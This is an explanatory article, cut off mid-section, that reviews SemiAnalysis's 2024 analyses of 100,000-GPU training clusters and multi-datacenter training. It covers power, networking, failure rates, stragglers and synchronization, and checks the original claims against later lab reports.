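# Dylan Patel on 100,000-GPU clusters and training across several datacenters

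## SemiAnalysis, and how one model is trained on many chips

Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, which work together on a single calculation for weeks or months. Most of these chips are GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel, and in 2024 the standard GPU for training was Nvidia's H100. In June and September of that year, the analyst Dylan Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published two articles on these clusters. The first, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), explains what it takes to power, connect and repair 100,000 GPUs on one campus, a group of datacenter buildings on the same site. The second, *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), argues that one campus would soon be too small and that the leading companies would spread the training of a single model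 over several.

Both articles cover a cluster's capacity, which is the amount of calculation its chips could do, and the size of a training run, which is the amount of calculation that goes into one model. The two are easy to confuse, but a company may own an enormous cluster and never use all of it to train one model, because it also needs chips for experiments, smaller models and answering its users.

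### Where the figures come from

Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, which was still a solo venture in 2020, according to the company biography *Dylan Patel*. By 2026 the firm had more than 85 people, Jordan Nanos told a conference of engineers in the talk *From Fab To Token*. Abram Brown profiled Patel that year in The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* and described the firm as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Patel wrote both articles with Daniel Nishball, and Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros joined them for the second.

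The firm's most relevant asset here is its database of datacenters. It covered more than 5,000 sites when the September article came out, and covers more than 6,000 according to the firm's current sales page. An earlier version of that page, *Datacenter Industry Model*, describes how analysts follow a site from bare land to running machines. County property records and permits are the first sign of a project. Repeated satellite images then show grading, foundations and steel. Once the shell is up, the analysts measure the roof, generator yard and cooling plant to estimate how much power the building can take. They use utility filings and freedom-of-information requests to find out when the electricity arrives. Finally, they compare all this with estimates of how many chips each company has received. SemiAnalysis supplements the public records with what it calls "supply chain tracking" and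 attendance at more than 40 industry conferences a year.

These methods work better for estimating a datacenter's power than a model's parameter count, which satellite images can't show. Other people can check a satellite photograph of a cooling tower, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the research group Epoch AI tracks large US sites from the same kinds of evidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, so the figures for both in the two articles are SemiAnalysis's own estimates, which the articles do not derive. These may well be good estimates, but they deserve less confidence than the megawatt figures.

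SemiAnalysis is also a business, and Nanos described selling research to investors and industry as the core of what it does. It lists large cloud companies, chip makers and big investors as clients for its datacenter database, and its recruitment page adds hedge funds and government agencies. In 2026 it became a partner in two investment funds launched by the fund company Tema, one for memory chips and one for optical components. The optical fund drew criticism in Taiwan. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026) reported accusations that the firm was both player and referee: early in June it had predicted delays for a new kind of optical link, shares in optical companies had dropped, and by the end of the month it was helping to launch a fund that buys such shares. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* restricts staff trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and the firm says it gives no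 investment advice. None of this shows that a number in the 2024 articles is wrong, but it does matter for the September article, in which SemiAnalysis promised to name the telecom suppliers that would gain most if its forecast came true.

That list of suppliers is behind a paywall, as is the last part of each article. The paid part of the June article contains a floor plan and priced bills of materials for four designs of a 100,000-GPU network. The free part of the September article ends just before the account of OpenAI's and Microsoft's building plans. Anyone can therefore check the engineering, but only subscribers can see much of the evidence for the boldest forecast.

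### How many chips train one model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error a little. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, a list of the rates at which the error would change if each parameter changed slightly.

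One chip would take far too long over this, so engineers make many copies of the model and hand each copy a different batch of the data. Every copy works out a gradient from its own batch. The chips then carry out an all-reduce, an exchange in which they add up their results so that each ends with the same total. Dividing by the number of copies gives an average, and every copy applies the same update. In the simplest version, with *N* copies, gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and a small step size *η*, the rule is:

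new parameters = old parameters − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

If two copies of a model compute gradients of 0.2 and 0.4 for the same parameter, both use the average, 0.3, and the copies remain identical. Engineers call this method synchronous training. Its great attraction is that, with batches of equal size, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one giant machine had processed all the data for that step. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all used it. The drawback is that no copy can begin the next step until the slowest has finished the current one. The data also crosses the network in bursts, because all the copies need to exchange gradients at about the same time.

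Splitting the data in this way is called data parallelism. In its pure form, each GPU must hold the whole model, which is impossible for the largest models. Patel and Nishball use the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, their estimate for GPT-4. Its weights and optimizer state (running records that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter) take as much as 10.8 terabytes, or 6 bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would fill 135 H100s and leave no room for the intermediate results of the calculation. Six bytes per parameter is also on the low side. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter. Storing those and a master copy of the weights as 32-bit numbers takes 12 bytes per parameter, which would double the total.

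So engineers have to split the model as well as the data, and they have two ways to do it. A model consists of layers, each of which takes the output of the one before. Tensor parallelism divides the work inside every layer among several GPUs, usually the eight in one server. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the eight must combine their parts several times per layer before the calculation can continue. Pipeline parallelism keeps the layers whole and assigns consecutive groups of them to different GPUs. The first GPUs hold the first few layers and pass their output to the GPUs with the next few, and so on.

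Put numbers on the example. Eight-way tensor parallelism cuts the 10.8 terabytes to 1,350 gigabytes per GPU, still some 17 times too much. If the engineers also cut the layers into 32 groups, each GPU holds about 42 gigabytes, and the rest of its memory is free for intermediate results. One copy of the model now occupies 8 × 32 = 256 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 has room for about 390 such copies, and data parallelism ties them together. (The 32 is only for illustration; labs choose the split to suit the model and the network.)

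The three methods need very different wiring, mostly because they differ in how often the chips must communicate. If a model has 100 layers and tensor parallelism needs four exchanges per layer in each step, one extra millisecond of delay per exchange adds 0.4 seconds to every step, during which the GPUs sit idle. Tensor parallelism therefore stays inside the server, on NVLink, Nvidia's very fast short-range connection. Pipeline parallelism moves less data, though still a lot, because a GPU has to send on its output only where one group of layers ends and the next begins. It can run between servers if they are in the same island, a group of GPUs connected by full-speed links. Data parallelism needs the least communication because each GPU combines gradients only once per step, and only with its counterparts in the other copies of the model. An extra millisecond of delay there adds just one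 millisecond to the step, so engineers send this traffic over the slower, cheaper links between islands.

That ordering explains most of what follows in both articles. It makes data parallelism the natural candidate for splitting training between buildings or cities.

### The claim that models had stalled

To explain why anyone would want 100,000 GPUs to train one model, Patel and Nishball first agreed with the sceptics of mid-2024 that AI had stood still since GPT-4. They thought compute was the only cause. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2e25 FLOPs (a 2 followed by 25 zeros), where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. In their view, every later model was roughly at GPT-4's level because nobody had managed to train a single model with much more compute than that.

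This was a reasonable account of June 2024, but their own examples show that "alone" is too strong. They estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B had used about as much compute as GPT-4 or even more, and they blamed inferior architecture for these models' failure to surpass it, so compute was not the only thing that mattered. OpenAI fits the claim poorly for a different reason. By their account, it had acquired more compute since GPT-4 but had used most of it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Its capacity grew while its largest training run did not, and that looks more like a commercial decision than an inability.

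Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that among models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, none had pulled far ahead. Nobody could yet observe what would happen at ten or thirty times that compute, so the diagnosis was a forecast that only the larger runs of later years could test.

### How much a 100,000-GPU cluster could add

The forecast rests on a calculation that anyone can repeat. A chip has a theoretical peak speed, and training never reaches it, because chips lose time to communication, to repeated calculations, to slow neighbours and to inefficient code. The share of the peak that does go into training the model is Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. The size of a run is then:

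training compute = peak speed of the cluster × MFU × time

Patel and Nishball put the peak of 100,000 H100s at 198 exaFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 99 in 16-bit (an exaFLOP is 1e18 FLOP). The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but they are less precise. They reported that labs were reaching an MFU of up to 35% in 8-bit and 40% in 16-bit on models with a trillion parameters. At 35% MFU, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) in 8-bit would take 1.98e20 × 0.35 × 8.64e6, or about 6e26 FLOP, which is about 28 times their figure of 2.15e25 for GPT-4.

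| | GPT-4's run, 16-bit | 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 100,000 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (exaFLOP per second) | 6.28 | 99 | 198 |
| MFU | 40–44% (implied) | 40% | 35% |
| Length of run | 90–100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.15e25 | 3.4e26 | 6.0e26 |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 1 | 16 | 28 |
| Time to repeat GPT-4's run | 90–100 days | 6.3 days | 3.6 days |

The 6e26 figure is sound, but a more striking one beside it mixes 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. Patel and Nishball wrote that the new cluster had 31.5 times the peak training speed of the roughly 20,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, on which OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Getting 31.5 requires dividing 198, an 8-bit speed, by 6.28, a 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic for both clusters, the ratio is 99 / 6.28, or about 16. The new cluster had five times as many chips, each a little over three times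 as fast.

The remaining doubling reflects a real difference between the chips. The H100 has an 8-bit floating-point mode, which the A100 lacked, and an operation counts as one FLOP at either precision. If a lab can train an equally good model in 8-bit arithmetic, these MFU figures imply that it gets 1.75 times as much training out of the same machine, rather than twice as much. If the lower precision hurts the model and the lab has to go back to 16-bit, the 28 in the table falls to 16. Either is a big jump from GPT-4, but 31.5 is the wrong figure for the size of a training run.

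Both totals also assume that the entire cluster trains a single model for 100 days and that MFU stays at the level labs reported. Patel and Nishball warned that unreliable hardware lowers MFU significantly, so the cluster would reach 6e26 only if very little went wrong.

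## June 2024: the power, network and failures of a 100,000-GPU cluster

### 150 megawatts

An H100 draws 700 watts. The processors, network cards and power supplies around it in the server draw about another 575 watts per GPU, and Patel and Nishball added roughly 10% for storage, network switches and other equipment outside the servers:

100,000 × (700 W + 575 W) × 1.10 ≈ 140 MW

They rounded this up to about 150 MW (155 in one place). For comparison, El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory, needs about 30 MW. Their estimate of annual electricity use, 1.59 terawatt-hours, averages 181 MW, so it probably includes cooling and electrical losses as well as the computing equipment. At 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $124 million a year, compared with $4 billion or more for the servers.

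Money was therefore less of a problem than finding a place with enough power. Patel and Nishball wrote that no single datacenter building could take a new 150 MW load, so people in the industry generally meant a campus when they spoke of a 100,000-GPU cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a test on about 98,000 H100s that Meta spread over four buildings. By the formula above, each building would need around 34 MW.

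Elon Musk's company xAI had so few options that it converted an old factory in Memphis to house its first Colossus cluster. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI built the cluster in 122 days. By September 2025 it had grown to roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a later version of the same chip) and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, with about 300 MW of power. The report called it the largest single cluster in full operation, excluding Google. Its power capacity was about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, close to the 1.4 calculated in 2024.

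### Islands and tiers

Spreading a cluster over several buildings makes the network more expensive, because the price of an optical link rises with its length. Each end of a fiber needs a transceiver, which turns electrical signals into light and back. Cheap transceivers reach about 50 metres. Those that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those with a longer reach cost more than ten times as much.

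The number of ports on a switch matters too. Suppose every switch has *k* ports and every GPU should be able to send at full speed to any other. A switch in the bottom tier must then use half its ports for GPUs and the other half for links upward. With three tiers, *k*/2 bottom switches with *k*/2 GPUs each form a group of *k*²/4 GPUs, and a top switch can reach *k* such groups, one through each port. The largest possible network is

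*k* × *k*²/4 = *k*³/4 GPUs

Nvidia's InfiniBand switch of the time had 64 ports, so a three-tier network could connect at most 65,536 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 would need a fourth tier, which would add about a third more transceivers. Ethernet switches with 128 ports can connect 524,288 GPUs in three tiers.

According to Patel and Nishball, nobody gave a large cluster full-speed links throughout, because the optics would have cost too much. Most firms built islands and oversubscribed the layer above them, giving it less capacity than the chips below could use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes such a network. Each rack holds 16 GPUs, 192 racks form an island of 3,072, and eight islands make up a cluster of 24,576. The oversubscription between islands is 7:1, so if every GPU sends data to another island at once, each gets a seventh of its normal 400 gigabits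 per second, or about 57.

Meta later decided that 7:1 was too restrictive. For its network of more than 100,000 GPUs, it cut the ratio to 2.8:1, both between islands and between buildings, as Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*. The delay between GPUs still grows with distance. It is 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between islands and 30 times as long between buildings.

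Some operators avoided the extra tier by joining their islands through the ordinary Ethernet network that brings in training data. Patel and Nishball mention one large unnamed firm that did this with InfiniBand islands, and Google did the same with its own chips. The GPUs in each island first add up their gradients, so that each GPU holds the island's total for one portion of them. Matching GPUs in different islands then combine their portions over Ethernet, and each island distributes the results among its GPUs. This is cheap, but the gradients have to share the network's capacity with the training data, and one burst of video files can delay the whole exchange.

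Inside an island, engineers had to choose where to put the bottom switches. Nvidia recommended the rail-optimized layout, which connects a server's eight GPUs to eight different switches. Each GPU can then reach more distant GPUs through just one switch. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, so the chips constantly exchange data. But the switches may be up to nine racks away, so the links have to be optical. The middle-of-rack layout connects all eight GPUs to a switch in their own rack. Copper cables under 3 metres long can then replace 98,304 optical transceivers, and the manufacturer can test the connections before shipping the rack. Copper is also cheaper, cooler and more reliable. One InfiniBand switch used 747 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 with optics.

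In discussing how to split a model across these islands, Patel and Nishball wrongly claimed that fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) does not work for very large models on many GPUs and is "effectively incompatible with pipeline parallelism". In FSDP, the copies of a model divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state among themselves so that no GPU has to hold a full set. It is hard to combine with a pipeline, which sends many small batches through the same layers in each step, because fetching the weights again for every batch would overload the network. But a month later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained with both. Meta's engineers used 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way FSDP on a total of 16,384 GPUs, and reached an MFU of 41%. They avoided the extra traffic by keeping the weights in place after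 the forward pass instead of discarding and refetching them. Salpekar and colleagues also combined FSDP with pipeline parallelism, on 98,000 GPUs.

### InfiniBand or Ethernet

Buyers in mid-2024 had three main options: InfiniBand, which only Nvidia sold; Nvidia's own Ethernet line, Spectrum-X; and Ethernet switches from various makers built around Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip. This is how Patel and Nishball compared them:

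| | InfiniBand (Quantum-2) | Spectrum-X | Tomahawk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit ports per switch | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Tiers to link 100,000 GPUs at full speed | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost | Highest | Lower, but with Nvidia's expensive transceivers | Lowest, with parts from any vendor |
| Addition inside the switches (SHARP) | Yes | No | No |
| Extra power for network cards | None | 5 MW | None |
| Engineering effort | Low | Low | High |

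SHARP is InfiniBand's best feature. In an all-reduce, the GPUs normally do the adding themselves, so each has to send out its data for the sum and then pass on the results. With SHARP, the switches add the numbers in transit, which halves the traffic and in theory doubles the useful bandwidth. The first generation of Spectrum-X needed a network card that used 50 watts more than the standard one and cost about $300 more. Across 100,000 GPUs, that adds up to an extra 5 MW and about $30 million.

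The drawback of Tomahawk 5 was that Nvidia had tuned NCCL, its software library for exchanging data between GPUs, only for its own networks. Patel and Nishball argued that anyone with $4 billion for a cluster could afford engineers to fix this, and they expected every large cloud company to do so and stop using InfiniBand.

Meta did roughly this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta tuned its Ethernet and InfiniBand clusters to perform equally well. For Llama 4, Si and colleagues rewrote much of NCCL for Ethernet, which cut the time per training step by up to 12% and let a job on 96,000 GPUs start as much as 11 times faster.

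The market also moved toward Ethernet. InfiniBand had more than 80% of it in late 2023, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). By 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), which lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI as companies adopting it. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) shows that Ethernet's share was still about two thirds in the first quarter of 2026, although InfiniBand sales had picked up strongly. Ethernet sales more than doubled again in the third quarter, but Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) links that growth to "scale-up" networks, which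 connect GPUs at very short range and where Ethernet competes with NVLink rather than InfiniBand.

The forecast was right about the direction, but "every" was too strong because InfiniBand is still growing. Moving to Ethernet also didn't free buyers from Nvidia, which became the largest seller of datacenter Ethernet switches by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches*.

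### How often something breaks

In synchronous training, one broken part can stop the whole job. Patel and Nishball illustrated this with the links between GPUs and their switches. Suppose each link lasts five years on average, or 2.63 million minutes. With 100,000 of them, the average wait for the first failure is

2,628,000 minutes / 100,000 ≈ 26 minutes

The arithmetic is right if links fail independently and at a constant rate, and if every failed link stops the job. The five-year figure is an assumption. Patel and Nishball also considered a network module used by Microsoft and OpenAI that halves the number of transceivers on the servers. Assuming a four-year life for each of these double links, they got 42 minutes.

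During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. Only 42 of them came from switches, cables or network cards. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption of some kind every 30 minutes and one caused by the network every five hours. The article's estimate of one failure every 26 minutes covers network links alone, so Meta's network failure rate is about a twelfth of the article's. One possible reason is that Meta had a switch in every rack, which allows short copper cables in place of many optical links.

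GPU problems caused 64% of the interruptions. Meta's report gives 58.7% because its table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of interruptions, but the correct share is 35.3% (148 of 419).

Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from 3.8 for Llama 3. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but they put the actual interval at 18 minutes. Failures apparently grew faster than the cluster, so scaling up in proportion to its size may underestimate them.

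| Basis | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Links alone, five-year life (Patel and Nishball) | 26 minutes |
| Llama 3, all causes, scaled up | 30 minutes |
| Llama 3, network only, scaled up | 5 hours |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, all causes, scaled up | 50 minutes |
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes |

### What a failure costs

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state from which training can restart. Patel and Nishball assumed a checkpoint every 100 steps and two seconds per step. In the worst case, a failure after 99 steps, the cluster loses

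99 × 2 seconds × 100,000 GPUs = 19.8 million GPU-seconds ≈ 229 GPU-days

A failure loses at most 198 seconds of the cluster's time, and about half that on average, since the average failure comes about halfway between checkpoints. With a failure every 26 minutes, the lost steps would waste around 6% of the run, but restarting takes much longer.

They preferred to recover from failures without loading a checkpoint. With data parallelism, other GPUs hold the same state as the one that failed, so a spare can copy it from them. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory is 640 gigabits, which takes 1.6 seconds to copy over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The cluster loses at most one step (2.3 GPU-days) plus the copying time (1.85 GPU-days). This assumes that a spare server is already running, the link runs at full speed, and noticing the failure and reconnecting the GPUs take no time.

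Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. A full restart took up to 10 minutes. If a cluster failed every 18 minutes and took 10 to restart, it would train for only 8 of those 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. Patel and Nishball had warned that a cluster without memory copying would spend more time restarting than training, and on these figures they were right, though they blamed the optics. The 44% also includes time spent repeating steps lost in a crash. Meta's steps took about 20 seconds, not two, so a cluster that saved a checkpoint every 100 steps would do so only every 33 minutes. If it failed every 18 minutes, it would often crash before saving anything.

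Meta divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group drops out, and the other 11 carry on. The repaired group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the next sum of gradients, after which it is in sync with the rest. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises the effective training time to 80%, assuming that all training stops for three minutes per failure. In their one full-scale test, training stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Counting both delays lowers the estimate to about 72%. They traced half of the first delay to a software bug and a power-smoothing system, and they had fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test.

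Effective training time matters as much as the number of chips for the size of a training run. If the 35% MFU behind the 6e26 FLOP estimate doesn't account for stoppages, a 100-day run would total about 2.6e26 FLOP at 44% effective time and 4.8e26 at 80%.

### Bigger racks and networks with spare paths

Patel and Nishball also worried about the reliability of Nvidia's coming GB200 NVL72, a rack in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. A single bad GPU or optical link could take down the whole multi-million-dollar rack, instead of a server with eight GPUs. They believed that circuitry Nvidia had added to its new chips would predict failures.

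A year later, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 racks. The copper backplane that carries the NVLink connections remained unreliable even after long testing, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults were poor. (The 2024 article had described copper as the reliable choice, but for ordinary network cables.) A rack cost a large cloud company about $3.9 million with networking and storage. Owning and running a GB200 cost 1.6 times as much per GPU as an H100, so it had to train at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of 2025. By May 2026, OpenAI was training its leading models on GB200s, according to its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

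The other worry was that each GPU's only route to the rest of the cluster was a single network card. If the card, its transceiver or its link failed, the whole server became unusable. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom addressed this with an Ethernet protocol called MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), which Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. The companies divide a card's 800-gigabit connection into, for example, eight 100-gigabit ports and connect each port to a different switch in a separate parallel network. The card spreads the packets of every transfer over hundreds of paths. Each packet carries the memory address where it belongs, so packets can arrive in any order. When a packet goes missing, the card stops using that path within microseconds and resends the packet on another. With eight ports, losing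 one reduces the card's speed by an eighth, and the job keeps running.

The same trick makes the network smaller. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits can serve as one with 512 ports at 100 gigabits. Two tiers of *k*-port switches connect *k*²/2 GPUs, so 512-port switches can connect 131,072. A two-tier network needs two thirds of the optics and three fifths of the switches of a three-tier network.

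MRC has also worked in production. During a training run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a switch repeatedly cut four links, three of them to servers in the job. Training slowed by about a quarter for a minute and then recovered. In another run, on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four second-tier switches without stopping the job. But all the ports on a network card can depend on one transceiver, and if it fails, the card loses every path at once and the job cannot continue. Araujo and colleagues say such failures are rare and suggest that a different optical design might prevent them.

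## September 2024: how one model could be trained across several campuses

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that companies were working on clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs for the following year. At the June article's 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, such a cluster needs about 450 MW. They argued that companies could no longer get the power, permits and buildings for a cluster that size in one place as fast as they wanted. US figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* support this argument. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and the most spare capacity Epoch found at any gas power plant was about 800 MW. Several smaller campuses could draw on different parts of the grid, but chips on separate campuses would have to train one model together.

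### Latency and Amdahl's law

Light travels through fiber at about 208,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between the US coasts takes at least 43.2 milliseconds, and telecom equipment adds more delay. Patel and colleagues thought this delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training.

It would certainly ruin tensor parallelism. The 100-layer model in the earlier example needs 400 exchanges per step, so a single one-way crossing per exchange would add 8.6 seconds to every step. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, and a round trip adds 43 milliseconds. That is 0.2% of the step time in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, which was about 20 seconds. Synchronous training can therefore work over this distance if each campus holds complete copies of the model and the steps are long.

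The article's other theoretical objection was Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program can gain from more processors. If a share *s* of the running time stays the same however many processors there are, then *N* times as many processors speed up the program by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

A cluster that spends 5% of each step on synchronization would be 1.90 times as fast with twice the GPUs and 3.48 times as fast with four times the GPUs, if synchronization took as long as before. It could never be more than 20 times as fast, because that synchronization time would remain. Patel and colleagues warned of a point at which doubling the number of GPUs increases speed by no more than 1%. This cluster would have to grow about 940-fold to reach that point.

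The formula also assumes that the amount of data per step stays the same. Labs can increase it as they add chips, which keeps the share of time lost to synchronization from growing. But beyond a certain batch size, more data per step improves the model very little.

### Stragglers

In synchronous training, one chip that is 10% slow (a "straggler") makes the whole run 10% slower. Patel and colleagues gave the example of a run at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in which MFU fell from 40% to 30% between steps 7,500 and 19,000. They wrote that one chip after another had become slightly slower, and that MFU recovered once ByteDance removed these chips and restarted from a checkpoint. On a million GPUs, the same decline would be like leaving 250,000 of them idle, worth more than $10 billion by their estimate.

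*MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's paper on its training system, gives a different explanation for this kind of gradual decline. The engineers found some slow machines, which took about 10% longer to do the same calculations, but removing them improved MFU by only about 0.7%. The decline came from software, where some PyTorch operations and irregular garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free memory, made the GPUs start their gradient exchange at increasingly different times. MFU stopped falling after the engineers changed the code. If this is the run in the article's chart, the article's explanation is wrong.

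Even so, stragglers are a problem. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024 and simulated how fast each would have run without stragglers. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Faulty machines caused most of the delay in only 1.7% of the affected jobs, but those jobs took three times as long as they would have without stragglers. Larger jobs were not noticeably more affected, perhaps because ByteDance's engineers watched them more closely.

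### Errors that nobody notices

A faulty chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In synchronous training, the wrong number goes into the sum of the gradients and from there into every copy of the model. Some errors are harmless, and others make the gradient suddenly enormous, which is easy to see on a chart. But bad data or poorly chosen settings can cause the same spikes, and some corruption causes none. In SemiAnalysis' tests of rented H100s, a machine passed Nvidia's diagnostic program even though a switch chip in the machine was adding numbers incorrectly.

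Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two when it trained its first Gemini models, according to its technical report *Gemini* (2023). For a later generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any step with suspicious results and compares the chips' intermediate values to find the faulty chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, which is about one in every 6,700 steps overall. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) still calls silent corruption a critical challenge.

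### Synchronizing less often

Patel and colleagues' main solution to the distance between sites was hierarchical training. Buildings on one campus, less than a kilometre apart, synchronize often, campuses within 100 kilometres of each other less often, and more distant regions least often. The campuses can differ in size. If campus A has 100,000 GPUs and campus B has 75,000, B gets a batch 75% as large so that both finish at about the same time. A's result then gets a weight of 57% (100/175) in the average, and B's gets 43%.

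If the campuses combine their gradients at every step, the result is the same as on one large machine. If they combine them only every ten steps, the copies of the model drift apart in between, and their average may be worse than one model trained on all the data. The article did not say how many steps the campuses could skip before the model got noticeably worse.

It also claimed that stragglers would do less harm, because most of them are slow for only a few steps. The ByteDance data fit this only partly. Lin and colleagues found that most steps in an affected job were slow by about the same amount. In 39% of these jobs, the main cause was the last pipeline stage, which had more work than the others. Every copy of the model has that problem at every step, so synchronizing less often would not help. Uneven text lengths affected about another 21%. They slow a different copy each time, so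 the delays would partly even out over many steps.

The article's more radical proposal was to bring back asynchronous training. Google had used it in DistBelief, which Jeff Dean and colleagues described in 2012, to train models for search, autocompletion and advertising on thousands of processor cores. A central machine, the parameter server, holds the master copy of the model. Each replica fetches the parameters, trains on its own data for a few steps and sends back its changes. The server applies these changes as they arrive, so no replica has to wait for the others. For very large clusters, Patel and colleagues proposed several tiers of servers, in which local servers update often and pass their results to higher tiers.

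In asynchronous training, updates can be out of date by the time they arrive. Suppose a parameter stands at 6, its best value is 10, and two replicas each calculate that it should rise by 3. Synchronous training averages the two changes and gets 9. A simple parameter server applies one after the other and gets 12. Labs had gone back to synchronous training because newer kinds of models did not train reliably asynchronously. Patel and colleagues acknowledged the problem but wrote that OpenAI "will be able to solve" it with better optimizers, and offered no evidence for this claim.

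They also expected labs to borrow from Branch-Train-Merge, a method from Meta. Engineers make several copies of an existing model, train each on a different part of the data and merge them at the end. The copies hardly need to communicate, so distance doesn't matter. But they conceded that nobody knew how to do the merging well for models as large as GPT-3 or GPT-4, and the method is of little use without that.

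### Google's synchronous system

Google had already trained a leading model, Gemini 1 Ultra, across multiple datacenters without any of these methods. It used TPUs, its own AI chips. Google split the model among the chips within each SuperPod, its name for a group of tightly connected chips, and used data parallelism across SuperPods. *Gemini* reports that Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. When hardware failed, the system restored the model from an intact copy in memory. This helped raise goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 85% to 97%.

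According to Patel and colleagues, software called MegaScaler divides training among groups of chips on one campus or on several in the same region. It works with Pathways, Google's system for controlling many chips from one program. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small models, mentions Pathways together with a "MegaScale XLA compiler", which may be the same software or part of it.

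The article described MegaScaler as a strength that might become a "crutch". If the industry moved to asynchronous training, Google might have to rewrite much of its software, though the article said Google was capable of this. But Google's next generations of models did not need asynchronous training. *Gemini 2.5* describes synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple datacenters, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* reports 93% goodput for that run. Google's sites were fairly close together, however, so the run provides little evidence about training from coast to coast.

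### Moving 400 terabytes

Patel and colleagues expected multi-campus clusters to train models with 100 trillion parameters or more, over 50 times their estimate for GPT-4. At 4 bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights is 400 terabytes, or 3.2 petabits. They assumed that links between campuses in the same region would soon carry 5 petabits per second, and links between regions 1 petabit per second:

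3.2 petabits / 5 petabits per second = 0.64 seconds

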